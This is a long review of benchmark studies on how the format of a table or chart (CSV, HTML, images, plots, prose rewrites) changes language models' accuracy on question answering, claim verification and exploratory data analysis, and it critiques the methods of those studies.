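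| Format | Tokens per synthetic table | Synthetic tables, exact answers (%) | HiTab, exact answers (%) | HiTab, numbers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 149 | 80.8 | 26.6 | 51.5 |
| Markdown | 217 | 81.0 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| LaTeX | 227 | 77.7 | 29.2 | 52.7 |
| HTML | 392 | 81.2 | 29.5 | 51.9 |

On the synthetic tables, HTML used more than twice as many tokens as CSV and scored 0.4 points higher. LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science, was the only format that clearly did worse, mostly because of one model, Qwen3-235B. The structure of the table mattered far more than the format. With Markdown, accuracy fell from 84.5% on tables with one row of headings to 73.5% on tables with several levels of headings. Kim and colleagues designed their own format, LTEM, to mark merged cells, but it scored only 0.2 points higher than Markdown on those harder tables.

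The ranking changed on HiTab, where LaTeX moved from last to second and CSV fell to last. HTML's 2.9-point lead over CSV shrank to 0.4 points when Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers and allowed a small tolerance. Much of the original gap may therefore come from how the models wrote their answers rather than how well they understood the tables.

The synthetic test may also understate the effect of format. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer. This removed many of the hard questions where a good layout might have helped.

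For a capable model and an ordinary table, choosing between CSV, Markdown and HTML usually changes accuracy by only a point or two, so an analyst can reasonably pick the shortest. TQA-Bench supports this indirectly. The small models that depended on Markdown got fewer than half of its questions right at the shortest input length, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 95.9% and 97.4% at all four lengths, so a better format could add little. But Qiu and colleagues tested Gemini only with Markdown, and the wrong options for numerical questions were a quarter, twice or three times the right answer, so the benchmark would not reveal small errors.

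A model can score about the same with two table formats and still answer some questions differently. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with LTEM and LaTeX. Over three runs, it was right with LTEM but wrong with LaTeX 275 times, and the reverse happened 253 times. These cases made up about 4% of all comparisons. Some of the differences would have occurred even if the researchers had repeated the same format.

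### Tables rewritten as sentences

The Megagon Labs report mentioned earlier summarises an experiment on tables partly rewritten as prose, from *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025). GPT-4o chose some columns of each table and wrote sentence templates for them. Software then filled in the values and replaced the original columns with a single column of sentences. In the running example, columns A and B might become "System A made 11 errors and system B made 4."

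| Percentage correct | Original table | Partly in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the table | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the table | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reading the table | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Model that writes a database query | 69.1 | 38.7 |
| XiYan, a more elaborate query system | 69.6 | 24.1 |
| Weaver, which combines queries and reading | 62.2 | 57.7 |

The two query systems lost the most accuracy because a query for the largest value in column A fails when column A no longer exists. They had been the most accurate on the original tables, so the best method depends on the format of the data. Weaver was the most accurate on the rewritten tables because it can query the remaining columns and have a language model read the sentences.

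When a table's headings were missing or unclear, language models often did better with a version rewritten as sentences, which explains what each value means. Long tables lowered scores more than rewriting them as sentences did. On tables of at least 100 rows, GPT-4o scored 28.9% with the original and 27.1% with the sentences.

### The same table as text and as an image

Several studies have reported that models do as well or better with a picture of a table as with its text. In *Texts or Images?*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,600 questions from six existing datasets. They divided the questions equally between small and large tables, and between retrieval questions, where the answer appears word for word in the table, and reasoning questions, where the model has to derive it. A table counted as large if it exceeded both 288 tokens as text and two million pixels as an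 image, so many of the large tables were far smaller than the databases in TQA-Bench.

One study paired seven vision-language models with the text-only models they were built on. For the one large pair, with 72 billion parameters, it concluded that tables are more effective as images than as text.

| Exact answers (%) | Large, reasoning | Large, retrieval | Small, reasoning | Small, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
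| Text-only model, text | 29.2 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 81.3 |
| Vision-language model, image | 46.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 87.7 |
| Vision-language model, text | 46.8 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 88.1 |
| Vision-language model, both | 51.5 | 78.2 | 70.0 | 89.4 |

The conclusion rests on the first two rows, which differ in the model as well as the format. The vision-language model has had extra training, and it scores higher than its text-only relative even when both receive text. Comparing the vision-language model's scores on images with its own scores on text removes this difference. For reasoning about large tables, images appear to add 17.3 points when the models differ, but they lower the score by 0.3 points when the model is the same. Images are still 6.4 points better for reasoning about small tables, but text is better for retrieval from both small and large tables. Averaged over the four groups, the vision-language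 model scored 69.2% with images and 68.6% with text, so the results favour the model much more than the image format.

Giving the models each table as both text and an image produced the highest score in three of the four groups. With the six smaller pairs, text was clearly better than images for large tables, probably because those models struggle with large images.

Other comparisons within a single model, like those by Ahsan and colleagues described earlier, favor text in some cases and images in others. In *TeleTables*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the newer Qwen3-VL-8B work through tables in several steps. On one dataset it scored 81.8% with images and 72.2% with JSON, the best text format reported. On two others, it scored only one or two points higher with images, which is within the stated uncertainty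 of about three points. The model also needed fewer steps with images.

A table can take fewer tokens as an image than as text. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compresses each table image to 64 tokens. On long financial documents, Qwen 3.5-9B scored 8.5 points higher with this method than with Markdown, using 23% fewer tokens. The method also has a model identify the relevant tables, so the gain may not come entirely from the compressed images. For Qwen3-VL-8B and the Gemma models, the choice between the method and Markdown was a trade-off between accuracy and length.

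### Whole pages as text, images or both

Tables often reach a model inside reports that also contain diagrams and screenshots. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on documents of up to 50 pages. The models received text extracted by software, images of the pages, or both. The documents came from two collections, one of a company's support articles and one of longer public documents.

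With the full documents, average accuracy on the support articles was 63.0% from text, 69.8% from images and 72.3% from both. On the public documents, it was 57.1% from text, 65.6% from images and 64.2% from both. Images took about twice as long as text (7.0 seconds per question, compared with 3.7) and cost nearly twice as much.

These results don't show that images are better for tables, because the text and the images didn't contain the same information. About 94% of the questions on the support articles needed visual evidence, some of which the extracted text could not contain, and the extraction software also missed some words.

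Adding text to the images could also lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on the public documents, although GPT-5.4 gained more than five points on the support articles.

In every setting, 19% to 25% of questions were answered correctly with exactly one of the two formats. That format was more often the image, but in every setting it was sometimes the text, so a system that always picked the right format would be more accurate than one that used either format alone.

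### Choosing a format for each question

A router is a rule or a small model that makes this choice before the main model answers. Zhou and colleagues turned their findings for small models into a rule called FRES. FRES sends a large table as text. It sends a small table as text if the question requires retrieval, and as both text and an image if the question requires reasoning.

They report that FRES improved accuracy by 10 points on average over always sending both formats. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the two models they tested, TableLLaVA, whose average rose by 19 points, while the average of the other model, Pixtral, rose by only 1.1. TableLLaVA did very badly when given both formats at once. On one dataset it scored 17.2% with both and 34.4% with text alone. Always sending text is a better baseline, and FRES beat it by about 2.4 points with each model. The rule also relied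 on a model with 72 billion parameters to classify the questions, much larger than the models it was choosing inputs for, which had 7 and 12 billion.

At each step of an analysis, TABQAWORLD has the model choose an operation, such as filtering the rows, and then decide whether to view the result as text, an image or both. Kwok and colleagues report a gain of 5.42% over the best fixed format.

Pottanigari and colleagues built a much simpler router that reads only the words of the question. They first ran every question with text and with images, and labelled those the model answered correctly only with images (13.2% of the training examples). They represented each question by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and trained a standard statistical classifier to predict the label. For a new question, the router chooses images if the classifier predicts that only they will succeed, and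 otherwise chooses text, which is faster.

| Held-out documents | Correct (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Always text | 63.6 | 2.5 |
| Router | 66.2 | 3.1 |
| Always images | 67.7 | 4.4 |

The router sent 26.8% of questions to images and gained 2.6 points over text. Choosing the same share at random would have gained about 1.1 points, so the wording of a question carries some information about which format will work. A perfect router would have gained about 13 points if the new questions resembled the training set. This router is faster than always sending images, but less accurate. It also does not use the document, so it cannot detect merged table headings or failed text extraction.

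## The same result shown as a table and as a chart

A paper can report the same experiment as a table or as a chart, and a reviewer should reach the same verdict on its claims either way. Researchers test models on this with claim verification, in which a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. For example, the count of 11 in week 8 refutes the earlier safety-case claim about system A, whether the model reads that count in a table cell or at the end of a line on a chart.

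*Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open vision-language models on the same scientific claims with a text table, a chart of the same numbers, or both. Most of the models did much worse with charts than with tables. The table-chart gap is the difference between a model's scores in the two formats.

### Two sets of matched tables and charts

Existing datasets did not pair tables with charts of the same numbers, so Ho and colleagues built two that did. One of them, SciTabAlign+, drew on a source with 136 tables from computer science papers and 372 claims about them, based on sentences from the papers. They could turn only 70 of the tables into charts automatically, leaving 162 claims. Many of the other tables had empty cells, unclear units or words in place of numbers. They drew each of the 70 tables as coloured bars, as bars with patterns instead of colours, as lines, and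 with the methods and the measures swapped on the axis.

Ho and colleagues built ChartMimic+ from ChartMimic, which pairs each chart with the Python code that draws it. They kept 52 bar charts and 24 line charts and extracted the numbers from the code into tables. Four language-processing researchers then corrected the tables and wrote one true and one false claim for each, 152 claims in all.

The models were prompted to think step by step before answering. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on supported and on refuted claims and runs from 0 to 100. Random guessing scores about 50.

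| Macro-F1 | SciTabAlign+: table | Chart (average of four) | Both | ChartMimic+: table | Chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 86.2 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 70.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
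| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

On each dataset, 11 of the 12 models scored higher with tables than with charts. Chart style mattered little on SciTabAlign+, where the average score across all 12 models ranged from 50.4 with patterned bars to 53.0 with coloured ones. Adding the chart to the table did not lower the scores of the largest Qwen and InternVL models and sometimes raised them, but it lowered the scores of several smaller ones.

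The largest gap on ChartMimic+ is weak evidence of how well models read charts, because LLaVA-v1.6-34B's score there, 33.3, is exactly what a model would get by giving every claim the same verdict when half are true.

Ho and colleagues also correlated each model's verdicts from tables with its verdicts from charts, claim by claim. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the correlation was 0.81 on ChartMimic+ but only 0.34 with coloured bars on SciTabAlign+. If the model gave each of the two possible verdicts about equally often, its table and chart verdicts matched on roughly 90% and 67% of claims, respectively. A model that is right 86% of the time with tables and 71% with charts would give matching verdicts on about 65% of claims if its mistakes in the two formats were unrelated. So with coloured bars, the model mostly judged correctly from a table the claims it got wrong from a chart. Every other model except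 Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an even lower correlation with coloured bars.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people have the same trouble by having two master's students in computer science judge 50 of the SciTabAlign+ claims, apparently one with tables and the other with charts. The scores were 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts, a difference of about one claim. A test with so few claims and readers could easily miss a five-point difference between the formats, but the result makes it unlikely that people lose anything close to the 18 points that the best model lost.

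### Why the gap nearly closed on ChartMimic+

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 17.8 points lower on SciTabAlign+ when a chart replaced the table, but only 2.0 points (about three claims) lower on ChartMimic+. Its scores on ChartMimic+ were higher than on SciTabAlign+ by 5.8 points with tables and 21.6 points with charts. The claims in ChartMimic+ were probably easier in general, but something also made the charts in that dataset much easier to use.

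One likely reason is that each ChartMimic chart was designed to present its numbers, while the SciTabAlign+ charts show numbers that researchers had chosen to put in a table, often because there were many of them or because small differences mattered. The values 84.1 and 84.6 are easy to tell apart in a table, but their bars differ by only a pixel or two on an axis from 0 to 100.

The claims also came from people looking at different things. Those in the original papers describe a table, where a reader can check the decimals. The ChartMimic+ researchers wrote their claims with the chart, the table and the code in front of them, and could drop any pair that seemed unsuitable. Someone writing with a chart in view tends to pick out what the chart shows clearly.

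Printed values could matter as much as either. Removing them from bar charts lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points in the graphical perception tests described earlier. Ho and colleagues do not report how many charts in either dataset had printed values. If ChartMimic+ had many more such charts, the models could have read them largely as text.

*Format Matters* did not vary these conditions separately, so its results don't show which one closed the gap. Printing values on the SciTabAlign+ charts would test one explanation, and having people write ChartMimic+ claims from the tables alone would test another. Until someone runs these tests, the 17.8 points are best taken as the drop in performance when an automatically drawn chart replaces the table a claim was written for. The drop may be very small for a chart designed to make the point in question.

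### How much of the gap comes from using images

*Format Matters* presented tables as text and charts as images. Ho and colleagues did not test images of tables, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of using a chart from the effect of using an image. Studies that tested table images give a rough idea of how much the switch from text to image contributes.

Two of the comparisons in the previous section also used Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its score fell by 8.4 points on telecommunications tables when they were shown as images, but did not fall on average across six general datasets. If showing the data as an image lowers this model's score by 0 to 8.4 points here too, at least half of its 17.8-point gap comes from having to read a chart.

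Tests of other models also find fairly small differences between text and image input. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 3 model scored 53.4% with HTML tables and 46.1% with images, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.4% and 54.6%. *TabularMath* (2025) reports an advantage of 0.89 to 3.07 points for text tables in mathematical reasoning. *VisTIRA* (2026) used mathematics problems instead of tables and found that GPT-5 solved 79.9% of them as text and 73.9% as pictures. Two newer but much smaller Qwen models scored only one or two points lower with pictures.

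In a different kind of test, whether the model received an image or text accounted for a larger share of the difference between charts and tables. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put a false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, such as a wrong value for one of the bars, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. They used only questions that the model could otherwise answer. Ten open reasoning models recovered from the error 69% of the time on average when they had the chart and 79% when they had its data table as text. The gap was almost as large for mathematics problems, where the image and the text had the same content. Models recovered 78% of the time with a picture of the problem and 87% with its text. Models may therefore find it harder to check their reasoning against any image, not just charts. Results varied widely between models.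 Qwen3.5-9B recovered 57% of the time with charts and 96% with tables, while Qwen3.6-35B did better with charts.

Images can also help. *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to identify the table cells that supported an answer. Their accuracy averaged over 30% with table images and under 1% with JSON, even though they often answered the questions better from text.

### Whether models see the chart but fail to use it

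A model that gives a wrong verdict from a chart may have misread the chart, or may have read it correctly and then failed to use what it read. Better image encoders would help only with misreading. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes by examining the internals of three of the open models as they worked on SciTabAlign+.

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. At each layer, a model holds a vector for every position in its input. A probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the claim is supported:

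p(supported) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the language model. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on 161 claims, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every claim. If a probe predicts the held-out verdicts well, the vectors must contain something related to the verdict.

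The scores below compare two probes. The last-token probe uses only the vector at the final input position, from which the model begins to write its reply. The pooled probe uses the average of the vectors at all positions, so it can pick up information that never reached the final one. Each score is the percentage of the time that a probe would rate a random supported claim above a random refuted one, so guessing gives 50.

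| Best probe score | Last token, table | Last token, coloured bars | Pooled, coloured bars | Claim without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 61.9 | 88.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.4 | 72.2 | 88.9 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.2 | 63.3 | 86.8 | 62.0 |

With charts, the pooled probes did far better than the last-token probes and better than the models' own answers. The difference was most striking for InternVL3-8B on coloured bar charts, where the pooled probe got 82.7% of the verdicts right and the model got 56.2%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode what the chart shows but do not carry it to the position where they form their answer.

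Kumar and colleagues think that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, while InternVL3-8B attends to it without using it to reach a verdict. By the last layer, the final position in the Qwen models gives the image only 4% to 11% of the attention it would receive if attention were spread evenly over the input. In InternVL3-8B the figure is 93%, yet that model was the least accurate of the three on most of the chart types.

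Asking models to describe the chart before giving a verdict also had opposite effects on different models. It raised InternVL3-8B's macro-F1 from 55.2 to 59.8, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 68.2 to 64.9 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 65.9 to 52.4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models invent details when asked to describe a chart they have barely attended to. Missing answers may explain part of the 7B model's drop. Its accuracy with descriptions was 45.7%, lower than its macro-F1, which is impossible if every reply contains one of the two verdicts.

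### How far the probes can be trusted

The probe results are weaker evidence than the gap between 82.7% and 56.2% suggests. Kumar and colleagues trained the probe on 161 labelled claims but gave the model none. They also took each score from the layer that did best on the test claims, which makes the scores too high. However, they report that the contrast between pooled and last-token probes on charts holds at every layer.

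A more serious problem is that the 162 claims share 70 sets of data, so leaving out one claim at a time usually keeps other claims about the same chart in the training set. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, and the chart came before the claim in the prompt. The image vectors were therefore identical for every claim about the same chart and could not contain information about whether a particular claim was true. An image usually fills many more positions than a sentence, so these vectors also make up most of the pooled average.

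The pooled probe could thus have identified the chart and predicted a claim's label from what it had learned about the labels of other claims about that chart. This would work if claims about the same chart tend to share a label. It could also work if they tend to have opposite labels, because Kumar and colleagues used part of the training data in each round to set the probe's direction.

The controls do not rule this out. Probes trained on the claim alone never see the chart. Shuffling the labels brought accuracy down to chance, but it also breaks any link between charts and labels. The same shortcut was available with tables, where pooled probes scored only 65 to 70, so it may not explain the whole result. Holding out all the claims about a chart together from training would settle the question.

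Even a flawless probe would show only that the information is present in the vectors. To show that the model's answer depends on it, researchers would have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. Kumar and colleagues read five replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in which the probe was right and the model wrong. Most contained values or names not in the chart, as they would if the model had simply misread it.

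*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same chart questions in three ways. If a question asked for the sum of two bars, for example, the model had to only list the two values in one call, add the correct values when given them in another, and answer directly from the chart in a third. Depending on the model, 40.2% to 75.6% of the wrong direct answers were to questions where the model had succeeded at both separate steps.

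This supports the idea that a model can read a chart and still not use what it read. When Wang and colleagues trained small add-ons that made the models write down the relevant values before answering, 90.2% to 99.6% of these failures disappeared. But the failures occurred when the models answered directly, without written reasoning, whereas *Format Matters* asked its models to reason step by step, so the same failure can explain only part of the table-chart gap. Wang and colleagues also found that always using the reasoned answer lowered accuracy on ordinary chart questions, because it replaced many correct direct answers.

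The size of the gap varied between studies, even with the same model and dataset. *Format Matters* reported that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.0 with tables and 61.1 with coloured bars, a gap of about 19 points. Kumar and colleagues used a slightly different prompt and got scores of 70.5 and 65.9, a gap of less than 5 points.

### Claims and figures from published papers

Other benchmarks use figures from published papers but do not show the same result in two formats. MuSciClaims takes figures from physics, chemistry and biology journals. *SciVer* (2025) has models check a claim against paragraphs, tables and charts together, and each piece of evidence supplies different information. Both benchmarks create false claims by altering true ones, and a model can sometimes spot an altered claim from its wording.

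In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by altering the evidence instead. They took real sentences from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and edited the table or figure so that it no longer supported the sentence, for example by changing a cell or swapping two names in a legend. They gave the models both tables and figures as images, so the input type was the same.

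Every model analysed by type of evidence still did better with tables than with figures. On the test set, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 81.7 with tables and 75.4 with figures, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 68.1 and 54.3. The use of images therefore cannot be the whole reason that figures are harder for models. Some of the difference may come from the claims, because the table claims and figure claims were different sentences. However, people scored 87.9 on a sample of 45 table items and 89.6 on 35 figure items, which suggests that the figure claims were not harder for people.

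Bao, Wang and colleagues later ran newer models on the development part of this benchmark, and the gap was much smaller for some of them. These are results from Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrue*:

| Percentage correct | Tables | Figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 8.9 |
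| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.3 | 64.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.3 | 61.9 | 14.4 |

The development set has 265 figure items, too few to distinguish a gap of about two points from none. The comparison also favoured tables, because the models received each table's text along with its image. Opus 4.8 received images shrunk to 1,568 pixels on the longer side, while GPT-5.5 received them at full size. This may account for some of the difference between the two models.

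Bao and colleagues argue that figures are harder partly because no model could detect some of the edits. If someone swaps two names in a legend, the chart is still consistent, so nothing in the image reveals the change. But the task is to decide whether the chart supports the claim, which doesn't require knowing that the chart was edited. Suppose the claim is that system A made more errors than B in week 8, and the swapped legend labels the line that spikes that week as B. A model that matches the legend to the lines will reject the claim. When an edit makes the chart contradict the claim, a model that misses the contradiction has misread the chart. Bao and colleagues also found some edits that did not contradict the claim, and the organisers agreed to remove the clearest cases.

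*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which 14 teams used the benchmark. The main score was pair accuracy, which counts a claim only if the system judges it correctly against both the original and the altered evidence. The best systems reached 98.1% by comparing the two versions of each table or figure, which a reviewer cannot do because a reviewer has only one version. When judging each version separately, Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2% on the development set. A model that is right about 86% of single items would be expected to get about 74% of pairs right, so these lower pair scores do not conflict with the table above.

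Teams could also submit runs that used the tables as JSON, HTML or LaTeX instead of images, and these runs were not clearly better. The best team that did not use the pairs scored 73.8% with images and 71.3% with JSON. This again suggests that it matters little whether models get a table as an image or as text, but the JSON tables were a poor test of this. GPT-5-nano produced them, and the dataset's creators found serious errors in 19 of the 100 they checked.

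Tables are not always the easier format. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on long documents. Table questions make up 37% of the total but 62% of those that no model fully answered even when given the right pages. Models scored 25 to 28 points lower on table questions that involved comparing or analysing values than on descriptive ones. With charts, only the analytical questions were harder, by 13 points. People may ask harder questions about tables because tables hold more exact values, so comparing average scores on unrelated table and chart questions can mislead in either direction.

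### The same measurements in a 2026 model

*Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) is the closest match to the design of *Format Matters* for a recent commercial model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on measurements of how much light a material transmits or absorbs at each wavelength, shown as either a text table or a plot. The questions were multiple choice, such as which of two materials has its dip at the longer wavelength, and software computed the right answers from the data.

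| Percentage correct | Silicon: tables | Silicon: plots | Gold: tables | Gold: plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 74 | 60 | 86 | 74 |
| With a little reasoning | 95 | 93 | 97 | 96 |
| Special decision mode | 65 | 70 | 82 | 80 |

Without reasoning, the model scored 12 to 14 points lower with plots than with tables. With brief reasoning before the answer, the gap fell to one or two points. In the decision mode, which returns a choice with probabilities, the model did better with plots than with tables on the silicon data. These averages combine plots and tables in different units, and the unit also mattered. With brief reasoning, the model lost 10 points on the silicon data when a table listed photon energies instead of wavelengths in nanometres, more than it lost with either kind of plot.

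The model responded differently to the formats even though its accuracy was similar. In 16 of the silicon tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the stretch of data that contained the answer and offered "cannot be determined" as an option. With a little reasoning, GPT-6 Luna chose that option every time when it had a table in nanometres. With plots, where the missing stretch appeared as a break in the line, it chose that option in at most 19% of cases.

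## Plots in exploratory analysis, supplied or drawn by the model

In exploratory analysis, a model has a dataset and perhaps a vague question, and must find patterns such as groups of points or a reversal in a trend without a specific claim to check. In several tests of this kind, models did better with plots than with numbers. This is the opposite of the result in claim verification, where they did better with tables than with charts.

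### Scatterplots added to raw data

In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet artificial datasets and asked for any patterns, trends or features of interest. Each dataset contained two to five separate clusters of points, a parabola that rises and then falls, or a straight line with one outlier. Each task had 100 datasets at each of four difficulty levels. The parabola, for example, became harder to recognise as fewer of its 20 points lay beyond the peak.

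Both models analysed every dataset under five conditions, for a total of 12,000 trials. They received the numbers alone, the right plot alone, or the numbers with either a blank image, a wrong plot or the right plot. An answer counted as correct if it gave the exact number of clusters, used a word such as "parabolic" or "quadratic", or identified the outlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the cluster and outlier answers, and the researchers checked about a tenth of the grades.

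The right plot helped both models in all three tasks, and it usually helped more when the pattern was harder to see. With four or five clusters, it made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as accurate and Claude at least 1.7 times as accurate. The blank image did not help, so the improvement came from what the plot showed. The plot also made Claude's mistakes smaller. With five clusters, Claude's count was off by more than one in 51% of responses when it had only the numbers, and in 8% when it also had the right plot.

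Giving a model the numbers along with the correct plot made little difference to counting clusters. For outliers it was generally harmless or helpful, perhaps because that task requires the values of a particular point. For parabolas it could reduce success. With five points beyond the peak, Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the plot alone as with both. GPT-4.1 showed a small effect in the same direction at the hardest level.

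The models' answers suggest a reason. Without a plot, GPT-4.1 often copied out the whole dataset before analysing it. Both models also reported means, ranges and variances more often when they had only numbers, and those statistics do not reveal a parabola. With only the plot, they wrote short answers about its most obvious features.

Claude almost never recognised the hardest parabolas, even from the right plot. With that plot, 91% of its answers used a word such as "logarithmic" or "sigmoid", compared with 25% from the numbers alone. Those words describe curves that flatten but do not turn down, so Claude apparently noticed the bend but missed the fall after it. The grading treated this the same as seeing no curve.

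Li and colleagues also listed the points in random order, which made the numbers harder to use than necessary. If a list is sorted by horizontal-axis value, a reader can see the other values rise and then fall, but with a shuffled list the reader has to sort the points first. A scatterplot orders the points automatically. Some of the plot's advantage may therefore come from sorting, and a sorted list would have tested this.

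These models are also old and could not run code. A few lines of Python would sort the points and fit a curve, but an agent still has to think of the right calculation, and recent models often fail to. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in real tables of 1,000 rows and had six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for them with Python. The models found 83.8% of the planted data-quality problems but correctly answered only 41.9% of questions about how the columns affect an outcome, such as which column's effect rises to a peak and then falls.

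When Jia and colleagues also let the models consult ready-made statistics and fitted curves for each column, the score on those questions rose to 68.0%. The gain was largest on versions of the questions that used business language and did not name the statistical pattern, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 65.1%. The software stored the fitted curves as data files, so a model can benefit from being given a fitted relationship even without a picture.

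### Plots that do not match the data

In the wrong-plot condition, Li and colleagues paired the numbers with a plot that didn't match them. For clusters, the plot showed a single cloud of points. For parabolas, it showed a straight trend, and for outliers, it showed the data before the researchers moved the outlying point.

Both models did worst in this condition. On parabolas, they succeeded less than half as often as in any other condition. They also used words such as "curved" and "nonlinear" less often than they did without the plot, in some cases only an eighth as often, although the numbers in the prompt still formed a curve. In the cluster task, they tended to report two clusters no matter how many the data contained, even though the plot showed one and most of the datasets did not contain two.

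The models pointed out the disagreement between the plot and the numbers in only 7 of the 800 cluster trials with a wrong plot. The prompt did not ask them to compare the two, and few people would check 120 shuffled points against a picture unprompted. But if someone puts a report's figures and data into the same prompt, and one figure comes from an earlier version of the data, the model may follow the figure without mentioning the mismatch. Redrawing every figure from the current data first would prevent this.

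### Time series as numbers and as line plots

A time series, such as the weekly error counts of systems A and B, is a natural candidate for a plot, and several studies have compared plots with lists of values. Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *BEDTime*, asked models to choose which of four descriptions fitted a series. These are the results for the two newest models they tested:

| Percentage correct | Values per series | GPT-5.4-mini, numbers | GPT-5.4-mini, plot | Gemini 3.0 Flash, numbers | Gemini 3.0 Flash, plot |
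|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 12 | 61 | 73 | 58 | 68 |
| Short artificial series | 12 | 84 | 88 | 75 | 83 |
| Artificial series of varying length | 24–150 | 76 | 84 | 68 | 77 |
| Newborn babies' heart rates | 300 | 96 | 98 | 95 | 96 |
| Long artificial series | 2,048 | 76 | 98 | 72 | 94 |

The models also had to say whether a single description was true of a series. Across both tasks, Sen and colleagues compared the formats 40 times with four commercial models. The models scored higher with plots in 38 comparisons and tied in the other two. The wrong descriptions belonged to series very unlike the one in question, so a model only needed to recognise the overall shape.

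Plots helped most with the longest series. A longer series takes more tokens as text, but about the same number as a plot. In tests of commercial models described in *KairosVL* (2026), a large, detailed plot took about 1,500 tokens, while a few hours of readings, one every half minute, took far more as text. Models given the text also copied out so much of the data that some replies reached the length limit, much as GPT-4.1 did in the scatterplot experiment. But length cannot fully explain the gains, because plots also helped with stock series of only 12 values.

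Models can do better with numbers than with plots when they have to find a single point. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, hid anomalies in series of 400 values. They scored models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms. On single-point anomalies, GPT-4o scored 5.71 with numbers and 2.61 with plots. On anomalies that lasted a stretch of time, it scored 11.95 with numbers and 29.88 with plots.

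GPT-4o was not useful for detecting anomalies at single points in either format. Isolation forest, a statistical method that uses no language model, scored 62.1 on them. Xu and colleagues therefore built a system that first predicts the type of anomaly, then uses isolation forest for single points and a Gemini model with a plot for longer stretches. It scored 65.4 on single points and 38.6 on stretches, better than any single method they compared it with.

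A plot's resolution can affect a model's accuracy more than the choice between a plot and numbers. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), GPT-4o answered 41.6% of questions about heart recordings correctly from plots and 40.1% from numbers. When the researchers halved the resolution of the plots, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 31.0%, and when they doubled the resolution, it rose to 44.2%.

Among more recent models, the clearest case of better performance with numbers than with plots comes from astronomy. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had models classify objects from their light curves, which record brightness over time through six colour filters. In another task, the models classified objects by how much light they emit at different wavelengths.

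| Percentage correct | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves, plot | 61.3 | 35.9 | 30.3 |
| Light curves, table | 74.6 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| Light curves, table with shuffled times | 68.3 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Light by wavelength, plot | 57.7 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| Light by wavelength, table | 51.8 | 57.7 | 25.6 |

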